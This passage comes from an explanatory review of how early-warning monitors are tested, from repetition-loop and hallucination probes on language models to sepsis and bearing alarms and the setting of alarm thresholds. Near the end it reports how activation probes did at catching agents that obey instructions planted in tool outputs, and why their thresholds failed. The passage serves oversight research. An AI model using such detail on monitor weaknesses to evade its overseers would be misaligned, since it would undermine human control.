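| Nonlinear score, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Network with memory, plus CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The last of these is a learned version of CUSUM, in which a neural network estimates the evidence instead of calculating it from known distributions. Its advantage over the linear score came more from better judgments of single tokens than from adding up evidence over time. It missed about three quarters of the onsets. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting until the end of the response, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens.

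The test set a loose limit on false alarms, at one per 100 tokens. A typical response has about 120 tokens, so this allowed more than one false alarm per harmless response on average. A stricter limit would have made the monitors even slower or less sensitive.

The gap between 11.5 and 1.3 tokens arises largely because the network reduces 33 measurements to one score, which captured less than a quarter of the estimated evidence per token. Recalibrating the score did not help, nor did adding a measurement of how much repeated answers contradicted each other. The minimum of 1.3 tokens is a rough estimate and probably too optimistic, because it treats neighbouring tokens as independent.

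Itkin trained the network on labelled hallucinations, so it had the records of past failures that many monitors lack. It still missed some hallucinations, and when it did raise an alarm, it did so about 11 tokens after the onset, which is about the length of the average hallucinated passage. A program could still protect readers by holding the text back until the monitor had seen the next dozen or so tokens, so that the alarm came before the reader saw the hallucination.

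### Slower recovery near a tipping point

Some systems change before they collapse, and an observer can measure the change without knowing what the collapse will look like. A healthy lake recovers quickly from a small disturbance, such as a burst of pollution, but it may take longer and longer to recover as it approaches a *tipping point*, beyond which it would shift abruptly to another state. Researchers call this *critical slowing down* and have looked for it in ecosystems and in people's moods.

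A simple model shows what to look for. Let x be the system's distance from its normal state, and suppose that a fraction φ of any disturbance remains after one step:

x(t + 1) = φ × x(t) + a new random disturbance.

In this model φ is also the *autocorrelation*, the correlation between each reading and the next. If the random disturbances have variance σ², the readings have variance σ² ÷ (1 − φ²).

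When φ is 0.5, half of a disturbance is gone after one step and the variance is 1.33σ². When φ is 0.9, losing half takes between six and seven steps and the variance is 5.26σ², about four times as high. The variance is higher because the system has not recovered from one disturbance before the next arrives, so their effects accumulate. A monitor can therefore watch for rising autocorrelation and variance in the latest readings.

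Rising variance alone does not show that a system is recovering more slowly. If φ stays at 0.5 but the disturbances double in size, the variance rises fourfold even though the system recovers as quickly as before. A single huge shock can also push a system past its tipping point without its recovery slowing first.

Another problem with much of the evidence is that researchers often study records chosen because they ended in collapse. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012), the ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated systems that collapsed purely by chance, with no approaching tipping point, and found that the usual warning signs appeared too often in the records that ended in collapse. A stable system collapses by chance when several disturbances happen to push it the same way. Just before the collapse, its readings drift in one direction, which looks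 like high autocorrelation and variance. Someone who studies only collapses may mistake this drift for an early warning, although it could not have been used to predict which systems would collapse. A fair test also needs records of systems that survived.

Litchiowong (2026) made such a comparison for online conversations in *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence*. The theory is that two people can gradually come to attach different feelings to the same words, until they suddenly stop repairing their misunderstandings. The data were 389 discussions between Wikipedia editors that ended in a personal attack and 263 that stayed civil. Litchiowong measured variance and autocorrelation over a moving window of five turns and calculated their trends just before the attack or the end of the civil conversation. A trend of 1 is a steady rise and −1 is a steady fall.

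| Measure | Trend before an attack | Trend in civil conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the difference in feelings | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| Variance of the difference in vocabulary | −0.33 | −0.13 |
| Autocorrelation of the difference in vocabulary | 0.08 | −0.06 |

The two groups clearly differed, but both variances fell before an attack, whereas the theory predicts a rise. Litchiowong suggests that the variance peaks earlier and falls as the conversation settles into its new, hostile state. That is possible but hard to test, because the explanation allows the variance either to rise or to fall. The rise in autocorrelation does fit the theory.

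The differences were also too small for a useful alarm. The best combination of measures, applied to the first 60% of each conversation, predicted an attack with an AUROC of only 0.628. The main measure, the difference in feelings, did not improve this prediction. A monitor also could not calculate this measure in the same way during a conversation, because it pools all of a speaker's turns, including later ones. In a second set of 1,169 Reddit discussions, the measure did not differ significantly between the two groups. Those discussions tended to be shorter and their labels were less reliable, which may explain the weaker result, but Litchiowong accepts that the signal may not generalise.

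### When the readings stop

All the methods so far look for a pattern in the readings, but sometimes the only sign of trouble is that readings are missing. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel, 2026) examines seven incidents at a computing centre in Göttingen, Germany, in which a computer abruptly lost contact with its graphics processors (GPUs). Five of the incidents had complete monitoring data. Temperature, power use and other readings showed no consistent sign beforehand, but some or all of the GPU readings disappeared.

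A monitor can treat a missing reading as evidence. Analysts often discard incomplete records or fill the gaps with estimates, which removes that evidence. Suppose readings go missing in 1% of intervals when a GPU is connected and in 90% when it is not. By Bayes' rule, the first missing reading multiplies the odds of a lost connection by 90. A network fault or a restart of the monitoring software can also cause a gap, so a missing reading does not prove that the connection is lost.

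In these five cases the gap allowed detection but not early warning. Bidollahkhani and colleagues dated each failure by the moment the flow of readings collapsed, so an alarm based on that collapse could not come before the onset. It could still come much sooner than the centre's existing checks. On 12 June 2025, GPU readings vanished at 7:30, but the health check, which was supposed to run every half hour, did not detect the fault until many hours later. Because the readings were ten minutes apart, an earlier sign may have gone unrecorded.

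The study does report positive lead times for a different kind of event, periods of unusual temperature drift. A detector that used both GPU readings and signs of trouble in the monitoring system raised its first alarm 70 minutes ahead on average, compared with 20 minutes using GPU readings alone. The medians were only 15 minutes and zero, so a few long lead times account for most of the average. Bidollahkhani and colleagues had no precise failure labels, so they identified the drift periods from the same GPU readings. The detector was therefore predicting further anomalies, which may or may not have been dangerous.

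The most useful warning in these data may simply be that a machine has failed before. All five fully recorded incidents happened on two computers, one of which lost its GPUs three times in ten months. Bidollahkhani and colleagues recommend giving such machines short, easily repeated jobs or taking them out of service. Identifying them requires a record of past failures, which a new machine does not have.

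## How is lead time defined and tested?

The lead times from the Göttingen computing centre depended on when the researchers took a temperature drift to begin, and every lead time depends on a similar choice. Some researchers examine each case afterwards and mark when the failure began. Others count back from the end of the run, or report when the alarm came as a fraction of the machine's whole life. The same alarm can therefore be early by one measure and late by another.

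### One alarm, three lead times

Suppose a pump runs for 500 hours and then seizes up. Engineers take it apart and conclude that a bearing began to crack at hour 300. The monitor's first alarm came at hour 320.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Back from the annotated onset | 300 − 320 | −20 hours, a late detection |
| Back from the end of the run | 500 − 320 | 180 hours, an early warning |
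| Share of total life | 320 ÷ 500 | Alarm at 64% of life, with 36% left |

The operator has 180 hours of lead time if the only goal is to stop the pump before it seizes, but if a cracked bearing is already an expensive loss, the alarm came 20 hours too late to prevent it.

Counting from the end requires no annotation, and PrefixGuard, the monitor in the phone-repair example, measures lead this way. But this method counts an alarm as early even when the trouble is already obvious. If the pump had been leaking visibly since hour 310, the alarm at hour 320 would still count as 180 hours early.

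Expressing lead time as a share of total life makes short-lived and long-lived machines look comparable, but it doesn't show how much time is left. With 36% of its life remaining, the pump has 180 hours, while a drill bit that lasts ten hours has less than four. The share can be calculated only after the machine fails, because nobody knows its total life until then.

Suppose the monitor had also sounded briefly at hour 40. Its lead time would then improve to 260 hours before the onset and 460 before the end, but the bearing was still healthy at hour 40 and the alarm was almost certainly a fluke. A test that looks only at the first alarm would count such flukes as long lead times, so it also needs a limit on how early an alarm may come.

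### Alarms that come too early or too late

By the early 2000s, several groups of epilepsy researchers had claimed to predict seizures from electrical recordings of the brain at least 20 minutes ahead, and perhaps as much as an hour and a half. Most had tested their methods on a few short recordings from just before seizures, with little or no data from times when no seizure was approaching. Winterhalder, Maiwald and colleagues (2003) proposed a stricter test in *The seizure prediction characteristic*.

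Their test sets two periods in advance. The *intervention time* is the minimum time a treatment needs to work. They call it the prediction horizon, which is easy to confuse with the warning horizon. The *occurrence period* follows it, and the seizure has to begin within that period. With an intervention time of 10 minutes and an occurrence period of 30 minutes, an alarm at 12:00 is correct only if a seizure begins between 12:10 and 12:40. If the seizure begins at 12:05, the alarm came too late to help. If it begins at 13:00, the alarm was false, and the seizure counts as missed unless a later alarm covers it.

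The same test shows that the pump's stray alarm was false. If the operator needs 10 hours to respond and accepts a window of 200 hours, the alarm at hour 40 predicts a breakdown between hours 50 and 250, but no breakdown occurs then. The alarm at hour 320 correctly predicts one between hours 330 and 530.

The treatment determines both periods. An implanted device that stimulates the brain may need only a few seconds of warning, whereas a patient who has to get out of a swimming pool needs at least tens of seconds. A long occurrence period makes prediction easier, but the drug or stimulation must last for the whole period, and the patient spends longer expecting a seizure.

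The test also needs a limit on false alarms, which Winterhalder and colleagues count per hour. The tolerable rate depends on how often seizures occur. Patients observed in hospital before surgery, when doctors reduce their medication, had up to 3.6 seizures a day on average, while patients with hard-to-treat epilepsy normally have about three a month. If a method caught every seizure but also gave 3.6 false alarms a day, half of its alarms would be false in hospital and 97% would be false at home.

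With these quantities fixed, it is possible to calculate how well pure chance would do. If alarms come at random, at a rate of F per hour, the probability that at least one falls in the right window of W hours is

P = 1 − e^(−F × W).

With one false alarm per hour and an occurrence period of 50 minutes, random alarms "predict" 57% of seizures. Alarms at regular intervals reach 83% because their occurrence periods never overlap. A method that predicted 80% of seizures under these conditions would therefore perform worse than alarms at regular intervals.

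Winterhalder and colleagues applied the test to a published method that compares the current recording with one taken long before any seizure. Their data covered 582 hours and 88 seizures in 21 patients. With an intervention time of 5 seconds, an occurrence period of 30 minutes and between one and 3.6 false alarms a day, the method predicted 21% to 42% of the seizures. By the formula above, random alarms would have predicted only 2% to 7%. The method therefore seems to have picked up a real signal, though it missed most seizures. Extending the occurrence period beyond 36 minutes raised the share of seizures predicted no more than it would have for random alarms.

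Two features of this test favoured the method. Five seconds suits a fast implant, but a test using that time gives little evidence of whether a patient could get out of a pool. The procedure also adjusts the method's settings on the recordings being tested, to give the highest sensitivity within the false-alarm limit. Random alarms do not have this advantage.

### PREWARN and repetition loops

PREWARN (pre-onset warning evaluation), a test published by De Negri and colleagues in November 2026, removes that advantage by fixing the threshold on separate data. They apply it to repetition loops in language models, scoring a monitor on three tasks: classifying a finished response as looping or healthy, detecting a loop under way, and warning of a loop before it begins.

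The test starts with a set of validation responses and a false-alarm budget, here 5% of healthy responses. The threshold is the lowest one that stays within the budget:

τ = min{t : healthy responses with a score of t or more anywhere ÷ all healthy responses ≤ 5%}.

The test then runs the monitor on new responses with the same threshold and compares its alarms with the onsets. The *early-warning rate* is the share of detected loops in which the first alarm came before the onset. This rate and the median lead time both leave out loops without an alarm, so the share of loops detected has to be reported with them.

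De Negri and colleagues generated ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts with Apertus, Llama and Mistral, three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts covered mathematics, programming, medicine and following instructions, and responses were limited to 4,096 tokens. The main test included 116 loops from Apertus, 284 from Llama and 315 from Mistral.

The main monitor was a *frozen probe*, a simple linear classifier that reads the values in one layer of the model while the model generates text. It was trained to react from 256 tokens before the onset. It was compared with six rules that needed no training. One was the length rule mentioned earlier, which fires only at the length limit. Three others measure repetition in the text, and two measure the model's confidence, which rises once the model is repeating itself. Random alarms, set to the same budget, gave the chance level.

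| Model | Monitor | AUROC | Loops detected | First alarm before onset, among detected loops | Median lead, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Frozen probe | 0.9994 | 100% | 66% | 172 |
| | Length rule | 0.9990 | 100% | 0% | −3,276 |
| | Random alarms | 0.8901 | 32% | 25% | −985 |
| Llama | Frozen probe | 0.9986 | 100% | 59% | 137 |
| | Length rule | 0.9988 | 100% | 0% | −2,958 |
| | Random alarms | 0.8810 | 29% | 34% | −632 |
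| Mistral | Frozen probe | 0.9916 | 99% | 26% | −108 |
| | Length rule | 0.9995 | 100% | 0% | −3,688 |
| | Random alarms | 0.9026 | 35% | 17% | −1,254 |

On Llama and Mistral, the length rule has a higher AUROC than the probe, although it can never warn of anything. Even random alarms, which contain no information about loops, have an AUROC of about 0.89. Looping responses run to the length limit while most healthy ones stop sooner, so they have more tokens where a random alarm can occur.

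The probes gave real warnings on Apertus and Llama. A random alarm can fall anywhere in a response, so its chance of coming before the onset of a loop depends only on where the loop begins. Among detected loops, the probes beat this chance level by 41 percentage points on Apertus, 25 on Llama and 10 on Mistral. The gap is wider across all loops, because about two thirds of them had no random alarm and only 6% to 10% had one before the onset.

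None of the untrained rules warned much more often than chance. The highest rates were 30% on Apertus, 36% on Llama and 20% on Mistral. De Negri and colleagues explain that repetition appears in the text only after the first cycle of a loop is complete, and that the model's confidence rises only when it begins to repeat that cycle, so both signs appear after the loop has begun.

On Mistral, the probe flagged tokens just before a loop about as often as tokens long before it, so it gave no clear warning that a loop was coming. It still detected nearly all the loops once they had started, so it is useful for stopping them but not for preventing them.

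A more elaborate version, the *adapted probe*, trains small additions to the model's layers together with the probe. It needs a second pass through those layers, because the model that writes the text must stay unchanged. At the same layer as the frozen probe, it flagged more than twice as many of the last 256 tokens before a loop, but its early-warning rate was only four to six percentage points higher. Most of the extra flags fell in responses that already had an early alarm, and many came long before the onset.

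### How timing disappears from the AUROC

The AUROC in these tests uses only the highest score in each response, so it does not measure how early an alarm comes. De Negri and colleagues showed this by rearranging the scores of three probes on Apertus. In one version they shuffled the scores within each response at random, which scattered the high scores over the whole text. The first alarm then came before the onset in 95% to 96% of detected loops, with a median lead of about 800 tokens. In another they kept only the highest score, which usually lay deep inside the loop, and the early-warning rate fell to 1% or 2%. All the versions of a probe had the same AUROC. Nobody could use the shuffled version as a monitor, because it moves scores from the end of a response to the beginning, but it shows that probes with the same AUROC can have almost any lead time.

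The metric engineers use to compare monitors can change which one they choose. The researchers ranked 27 ways of training the probe by AUROC on validation data, and again by how much of the text just before a loop each probe flagged in the test. The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.33. Ranking the probes by how much pre-loop text they flagged in the validation data predicted the test ranking far better, with a correlation of 0.94.

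A lead time is also hard to interpret unless you know how many false alarms were allowed. The table gives the frozen probes' early-warning rates and, in brackets, their median lead times in tokens.

| Budget | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43% (−38) | 18% (−250) | 8% (−300) |
| 5% | 66% (172) | 59% (137) | 26% (−108) |
| 10% | 75% (253) | 72% (368) | 38% (−57) |

The same probe on Llama can therefore be 368 tokens early or 250 tokens late, depending on how many false alarms the operator accepts.

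### New prompts and moved onsets

De Negri and colleagues kept two sources of prompts, competitive programming and medical reasoning, out of training. On these, the frozen probes' early-warning rates fell to 46% on Apertus, 20% on Llama and 12% on Mistral, and the median alarm came after the onset on all three models. The Mistral figure is below the 20% that random alarms reached on the same prompts.

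Much of this loss may come from a threshold that was too strict for the new prompts, rather than from the signal disappearing. The probes' false-alarm rate on these prompts also dropped, to about 0.3%, and the early-warning rates are close to those on familiar prompts with a 1% false-alarm budget (43%, 18% and 8%). An operator could lower the threshold, but would first need healthy responses from the new source.

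The choice of onset also adds uncertainty. The onset is a loop's first token, which comes before a reader could tell that the text will repeat, and De Negri and colleagues point out that a later onset would make every alarm look earlier. If every loop on Mistral had cycles of 150 tokens, and the onset were the first repeated token, the median lead would change from −108 to 42 tokens, and the same probe would count as an early-warning system instead of a late detector.

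Small corrections to the labels can have a similar effect. With onsets marked by the AI judge, the frozen probe on Apertus had a median lead of 68 tokens on the new prompts. After people checked the labels and moved some onsets, it was 33 tokens late. The test included only about two dozen loops, so a few changes were enough to reverse the result.

Tests also differ in how they treat an alarm before the onset. De Negri and colleagues note that the hallucination study described in the last section counted such an alarm as a miss, so a monitor that warned of every hallucination before it began would have failed completely. The rule makes sense for measuring the delay after a change, but the results cannot show how well a monitor warns in advance.

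### A lead time created by the baseline

Sometimes the lead time comes from the design of the test and has little to do with the monitor. *Auditing Frozen-Encoder Anomaly Detection Across Mechanical Systems* (Sánchez Andreu, 2026) found this problem in its own earlier version, which had claimed that a neural network trained on disturbances in gravitational-wave detectors could also recognise damage in machine bearings. The earlier version had reported a median lead time of 190 minutes on 17 bearings that ran until they failed.

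The monitor compared each bearing's vibrations with a baseline from early in its life. The first 5% of that life was a warm-up and the next 15% was the baseline, so the monitor could not raise an alarm until 20% had passed. The median alarm came at 20.19%. Of the 17 initial warnings, 15 came within a minute of the end of the baseline, and the other two within five minutes.

The "lead time" was therefore the remaining 80% of the bearing's life. A bearing that lasted 100 minutes would have a lead time of about 80 minutes, and one that lasted 400 would have about 320. Across the 17 bearings, the rank correlation between lifetime and lead time was exactly 1. A timer set to go off at 20% of each bearing's life, with no sensor data, would have had almost the same median lead time. Nobody could build that timer, or the original monitor, for a bearing still in use, because both require the bearing's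 failure time in advance.

Sánchez Andreu then repeated the test on nine bearings with the baseline set at fixed times after the start. Success required no false alarm in an early check period and a lasting alarm later. For comparison, the audit included a simple detector that used ten standard vibration measurements, such as average strength and spikiness.

| Monitor | Successes | Median lead among successes |
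|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 6 of 9 | 1.5 minutes |
| Ten standard measurements | 9 of 9 | 74 minutes |

When the network's baseline came from other recordings, it raised false alarms on eight of the nine bearings and succeeded on the other. The audit also found strong evidence that the software had never loaded the trained network. The stored outputs matched those of a network with random starting values, so the monitor's detections did not come from training on gravitational-wave detector data. Sánchez Andreu withdrew the original claims.

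Even the 74 minutes may not be advance warning of damage. The data contain no independent record of when each bearing began to fail, so the simple detector may have been responding to damage that was already there.

### Warnings about what doctors already know

A hospital alarm can come well before the recorded onset of a condition and still give the staff no new information. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection, is a common target for early-warning systems because prompt treatment saves lives. Researchers usually define its onset as the moment a patient meets a formal set of criteria, but doctors often suspect sepsis and act before then.

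*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined the Epic sepsis model, one of the most widely used in US hospitals. The model calculates a score from the patient's electronic record every 20 minutes. The study covered 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment, such as a blood culture or antibiotics, before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

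The researchers took each patient's highest score up to three different moments:

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first test or treatment order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the one that matters for a warning, about 5% of the flagged patients had sepsis. That is close to the rate among all patients, so an alert at that stage gave practically no information.

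The model's use of antibiotics as an input helps to explain the difference. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, and the order raises the score, so the model appears to predict sepsis that the doctor already suspected. To see how much of the fall came from this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders and used information such as vital signs and nursing scores. Its AUROC also fell, but by less, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's fall therefore comes partly from having less information so early and partly from its dependence on what doctors have already done.

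*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) separates the times of the alert, the first sign that staff have recognised the problem, and the recorded event. Suppose a doctor orders a blood culture at 9:30, the monitor raises an alert at 10:00 and the patient meets the criteria at noon. The alert comes two hours before the patient meets the criteria but half an hour after the doctor ordered the test, a delay that a lead time measured only from the criteria would not show.

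The formal onset of a hazard can come well after the time to act. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before onset under the Sepsis-3 definition, a common standard in research. A monitor that gave six hours' warning by that definition would, on average, alert them an hour after they would have started treatment.

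Later work suggests that the AUROC of 0.47 may be slightly too low. Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* that a patient's highest score tends to rise with the length of the stay, because longer stays produce more scores. In the Michigan data, patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, while the others stayed for a median of 86 hours. At one score every 20 minutes, that is about 15 scores against about 260. If the comparison used most of those longer stays, chance alone would have raised the highest scores of patients without sepsis.

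The remedy is to observe both groups for the same length of time. Do and colleagues paired each patient without sepsis with one who developed it, and cut off the first patient's record at the hour the second patient's sepsis began. In 40,132 intensive-care stays in Berlin, this raised the AUROC based on highest scores by 0.08. An increase of that size would lift the Epic model above chance but would not make it a good early-warning system. In the test on repetition loops, unequal lengths raised the AUROC instead of lowering it. The harmful cases were longer, so even random alarms had a high AUROC.

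Do and colleagues also compared ways of scoring a single model on the same Berlin data. The AUROC was 0.61 when they tested one prediction per patient, made six hours before onset, and 0.67 when they tested every hourly prediction. They prefer hourly scoring because it resembles real use, in which nobody knows when the six hours before onset begin. At a threshold that caught 80% of the hours before sepsis, the model raised 0.55 alarms per hour for each patient without sepsis. Silencing each patient's alarm for four hours after it sounded reduced this to 0.14, or about one false alarm every seven hours.

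### Rules for a fair test

Testers should write down the rule for the onset before looking at any alarms, and people who have not seen the monitor's scores should apply it. The onset should be the moment when a warning stops being useful. For sepsis this may be the doctor's first order, and for a pump it may be the crack or the final breakdown. If reasonable people would choose different moments, testers should report the lead time for each. The monitor's settings, such as the length of its baseline, must not depend on when the failure happens.

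The threshold also has to be chosen on separate cases, because one chosen on the test cases can look better than it is by chance. The test results should then include the number of false alarms that occurred. In another part of the bearing audit, Sánchez Andreu checked a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of normal readings. On new normal readings from three runs, it flagged 0.05%, 0.5% and 16.6%. Statistical methods can certify a threshold under certain conditions, but finding out whether those conditions hold still requires a test on new cases.

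Missed failures should be reported with the lead time, because a monitor's median lead can be longer if it catches only the easiest cases. Suppose two monitors with the same false-alarm rate are each tested on 100 failures, and the operator needs 15 minutes to respond.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms 60 minutes ahead | 20 | 0 |
| Alarms 20 minutes ahead | 0 | 50 |
| Alarms 5 minutes ahead | 0 | 40 |
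| Failures missed | 80 | 10 |
| Median lead among detected failures | 60 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Failures with enough time to respond | 20 | 50 |

Monitor A has three times the median lead, but monitor B gives the operator a chance to prevent more than twice as many failures. The most useful single figure is therefore the share of all failures that are preceded by an alarm early enough for the operator to act. Alarms that come too early to be related to the failure should not count, and the seizure test's occurrence period can be used to exclude them.

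The same figure is needed for random alarms with the same false-alarm rate, and for simple rules that would not be expected to work. Depending on the hazard, such a rule might use the length of a text response, the hours since a machine started, or whether a doctor has ordered a test for a patient. If the monitor cannot beat that rule, it adds nothing to what the operator could learn from the rule alone.

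Finally, the small number of failures limits what any of these comparisons can show. The 46% early-warning rate on Apertus with new prompts comes from 11 of 24 loops. If the loops were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 65%. The uncertainty may be greater, because each prompt produced ten responses and several loops may have come from the same prompt.

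## How should the alarm threshold be set?

A lower threshold catches more hazards and catches them sooner, as the tests on repetition loops showed. It also causes more false alarms, and somebody has to deal with each of them.

### Most alarms about rare hazards are false

Suppose one run in 1,000 is harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful runs and raises a false alarm on 5% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 runs, the operator would see:

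| | Runs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 4,995 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are real, or 1.8%. In general, if a share h of runs is harmful, the monitor catches a share d of them and the false-alarm rate is f, then

share of alarms that are real = hd ÷ [hd + (1 − h)f].

Better detection hardly changes the share of alarms that are real, which would rise to only 2.0% if the monitor caught every harmful run. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would raise that share to 15%, and cutting the rate to about 0.09% would make half the alarms real.

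The original monitor is still useful if reviews are quick. A reviewer who looks only at flagged runs examines about 5% of the total and finds 90% of the harmful ones. At ten minutes per alarm, that takes about 848 hours per 100,000 runs, or 9.4 hours for each harmful run found.

### Repeated checks add up

These figures count false alarms per run, but many monitors check a run at every step. If a harmless task goes through n independent checks, each with a false-alarm rate of p, the chance of at least one false alarm is

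1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% over five independent checks, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty (Gao, 2026, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*). Keeping that chance within 5% over ten checks would require a false-alarm rate of only 0.5% per check.

Checks on the same task are rarely independent, so engineers can't calculate the false-alarm rate per task from the rate per check alone. With ten checks per task and a 5% false-alarm rate per check, the rate per task is 5% if all ten react to the same harmless oddities, and 50% if no two ever raise a false alarm on the same task. Engineers can instead record the highest score in each harmless task and set the threshold using those scores. If the agent may retry a task, they should take the highest score across all attempts.

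### Why certifying a 5% budget takes 59 harmless cases

Engineers calibrate a threshold by running the monitor on cases they know to be harmless. The PREWARN test uses the lowest threshold that flags at most 5% of them. By chance, that threshold may flag more than 5% of new harmless cases. A *certified* threshold allows for this possibility.

Suppose an engineer collects m independent harmless cases and sets the threshold at their highest score, so that only a higher score raises an alarm. Let c be the score that exactly 5% of all harmless cases exceed. The threshold breaks the budget only if it lies below c, which requires all m cases to have scored below c. Each case has a 95% chance of doing so, and the chance that all of them do is 0.95ᵐ. For 95% confidence, this must be no more than 5%:

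0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ log 0.05 ÷ log 0.95 = 58.4.

The engineer therefore needs 59 cases. The same calculation gives 29 cases for a budget of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Rare hazards need the smallest budgets, so they need the most calibration data.

The 95% confidence refers to the choice of calibration cases, so up to one engineer in twenty who follows this procedure will get a threshold that exceeds the false-alarm budget. The guarantee also assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, so it can fail if users bring new kinds of task or an attacker shapes the inputs. Ten attempts at one task do not count as ten independent cases. Even when the overall false-alarm rate stays within budget, one group of users may get far more false alarms than another. The calculation uses no harmful cases, so it does not estimate how many of them the monitor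 will catch.

### Conformal thresholds hold the rate only on average

*Conformal risk control* needs fewer cases because it promises less. It keeps the false-alarm rate within budget on average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have drawn. If a threshold flags a share r of n harmless calibration cases, the method accepts it for a budget ε when

[n ÷ (n + 1)] × r + 1 ÷ (n + 1) ≤ ε.

A threshold at the highest score flags none of the cases, so r is zero and 19 cases are enough for a 5% budget. But with only 19 cases, the true false-alarm rate has a 38% chance of exceeding 5% and a 14% chance of exceeding 10%. More data reduce the size of the overshoot, but not always its probability:

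| With a 5% budget | Certified at 95% | Conformal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless cases needed | 59 | 19 |
| Threshold with 100 cases | Second-highest score | Fifth-highest score |
| Average false-alarm rate with 100 cases | 2% | 5% |
| Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% | 4% | 44% |

The conformal threshold is lower than the certified one, so it catches more hazards. It suits an operator who runs many separately calibrated monitors and cares about the total number of false alarms. An operator with one monitor and a strict limit on false alarms has more reason to choose the certified threshold.

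*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of threshold on language models as they generated text. In one test, two models worked on mathematics problems while a separate verifier model judged each step. The monitor raised an alarm the first time the verifier's estimate of how likely the work was to be correct fell below the threshold. Both kinds of threshold controlled false alarms as intended, and the conformal one caught more wrong solutions.

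The simple thresholds also raised alarms earlier than a more elaborate method, which learns how the scores of right and wrong solutions differ at each step. Their alarms typically came about halfway through a solution. However, Schirmer and colleagues measured the delay only for the wrong solutions that each monitor caught. The elaborate method caught more of them, and some of its late alarms may have been for errors that the simple thresholds missed.

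The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of calibration method. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, monitors that used the verifier caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions from the model Mistral, while those that used Mistral's own confidence in its words caught about half.

### Gao's audit of activation probes

Gao tested whether activation probes remain useful once somebody has to set a threshold. The audit covered four prediction tasks:

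- whether a request to a language model is high-stakes (the Models Under Pressure data)
- whether a model will refuse a request (the LASR data)
- whether an agent will obey a malicious instruction planted in a tool's output (AgentDojo)
- whether an agent will fail a task in business software (ST-WebAgentBench)

For each task, Gao compared a monitor that used only visible information, such as the text of the request, with a probe and with a combination of the two. Gao used separate harmless cases to set thresholds that, with 95% confidence, kept the false-alarm rate to at most 5% or 10%. The results below are for the 5% limit.

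| Data | Harmless calibration cases | AUROC of the combination | Caught with visible information only | Caught by the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 69 | 0.96 | 38% | 64% |
| LASR | 372 | 0.93 | 61% | 72% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.80 | 5% | 3% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.87 | No threshold | No threshold |

Gao ran an agent built on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, ten times in each AgentDojo situation and treated the ten attempts as one case. A case counted as a false alarm if any safe attempt raised an alarm, and as caught if any harmful attempt did. The test had 75 cases with at least one safe attempt and 38 with at least one harmful attempt, and 31 of these cases had both.

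One probe averaged the model's internal values over the whole request and had an AUROC of 0.92 on single attempts. With the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 harmful cases, and at 10% it caught four. As an extreme example of how this can happen, suppose 8% of harmless cases score higher than every harmful case and the other 92% score lower than all of them. The AUROC is then 0.92, but any threshold that keeps false alarms to 5% is above every harmful case's score.

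Gao's main probe, which read only the last token of the request, by contrast raised too many false alarms at the 10% setting. It caught 20 of the 38 harmful cases but flagged 18.7% of the harmless ones. The probe and monitor together caught 22 with a false-alarm rate of 20.0%, the same as the monitor without a probe. If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the main probe would have had only a 0.17% chance of a false-alarm rate this high. The two sets involved different user tasks, and the threshold evidently did not carry over.

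Grouping the attempts also made detection harder. When Gao counted only one attempt per case and recalibrated, the monitor without a probe caught 5 of 14 harmful cases at the 5% setting, compared with 2 of 38 with ten attempts. More attempts give each harmless case more chances to score high, which raises the threshold. The comparison is only suggestive, because changing the number of attempts also changes which cases are in the test.

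The AgentDojo result comes from one small model and one kind of attack, and the test had only 38 harmful cases, short of Gao's minimum of 40. The probe caught none of them, but its true catch rate could plausibly be as high as 9%. On ST-WebAgentBench, 23 harmless cases were too few to certify even a 10% false-alarm budget, so Gao set no threshold. The monitor raised no false alarms there because it could not raise any alarms without a threshold.

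The probes clearly helped on the other two datasets. At the 5% setting, adding one raised the catch rate by 26 percentage points on Models Under Pressure and 11 on LASR. Some LASR test requests had appeared in the training data, but the gain was still 8 points without them. Gao had seen earlier results on both datasets, so this evidence is weaker than a fresh test would be. At both budgets, the combination fell short of Gao's target of catching 80% of harmful cases.

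### What each extra alarm is worth

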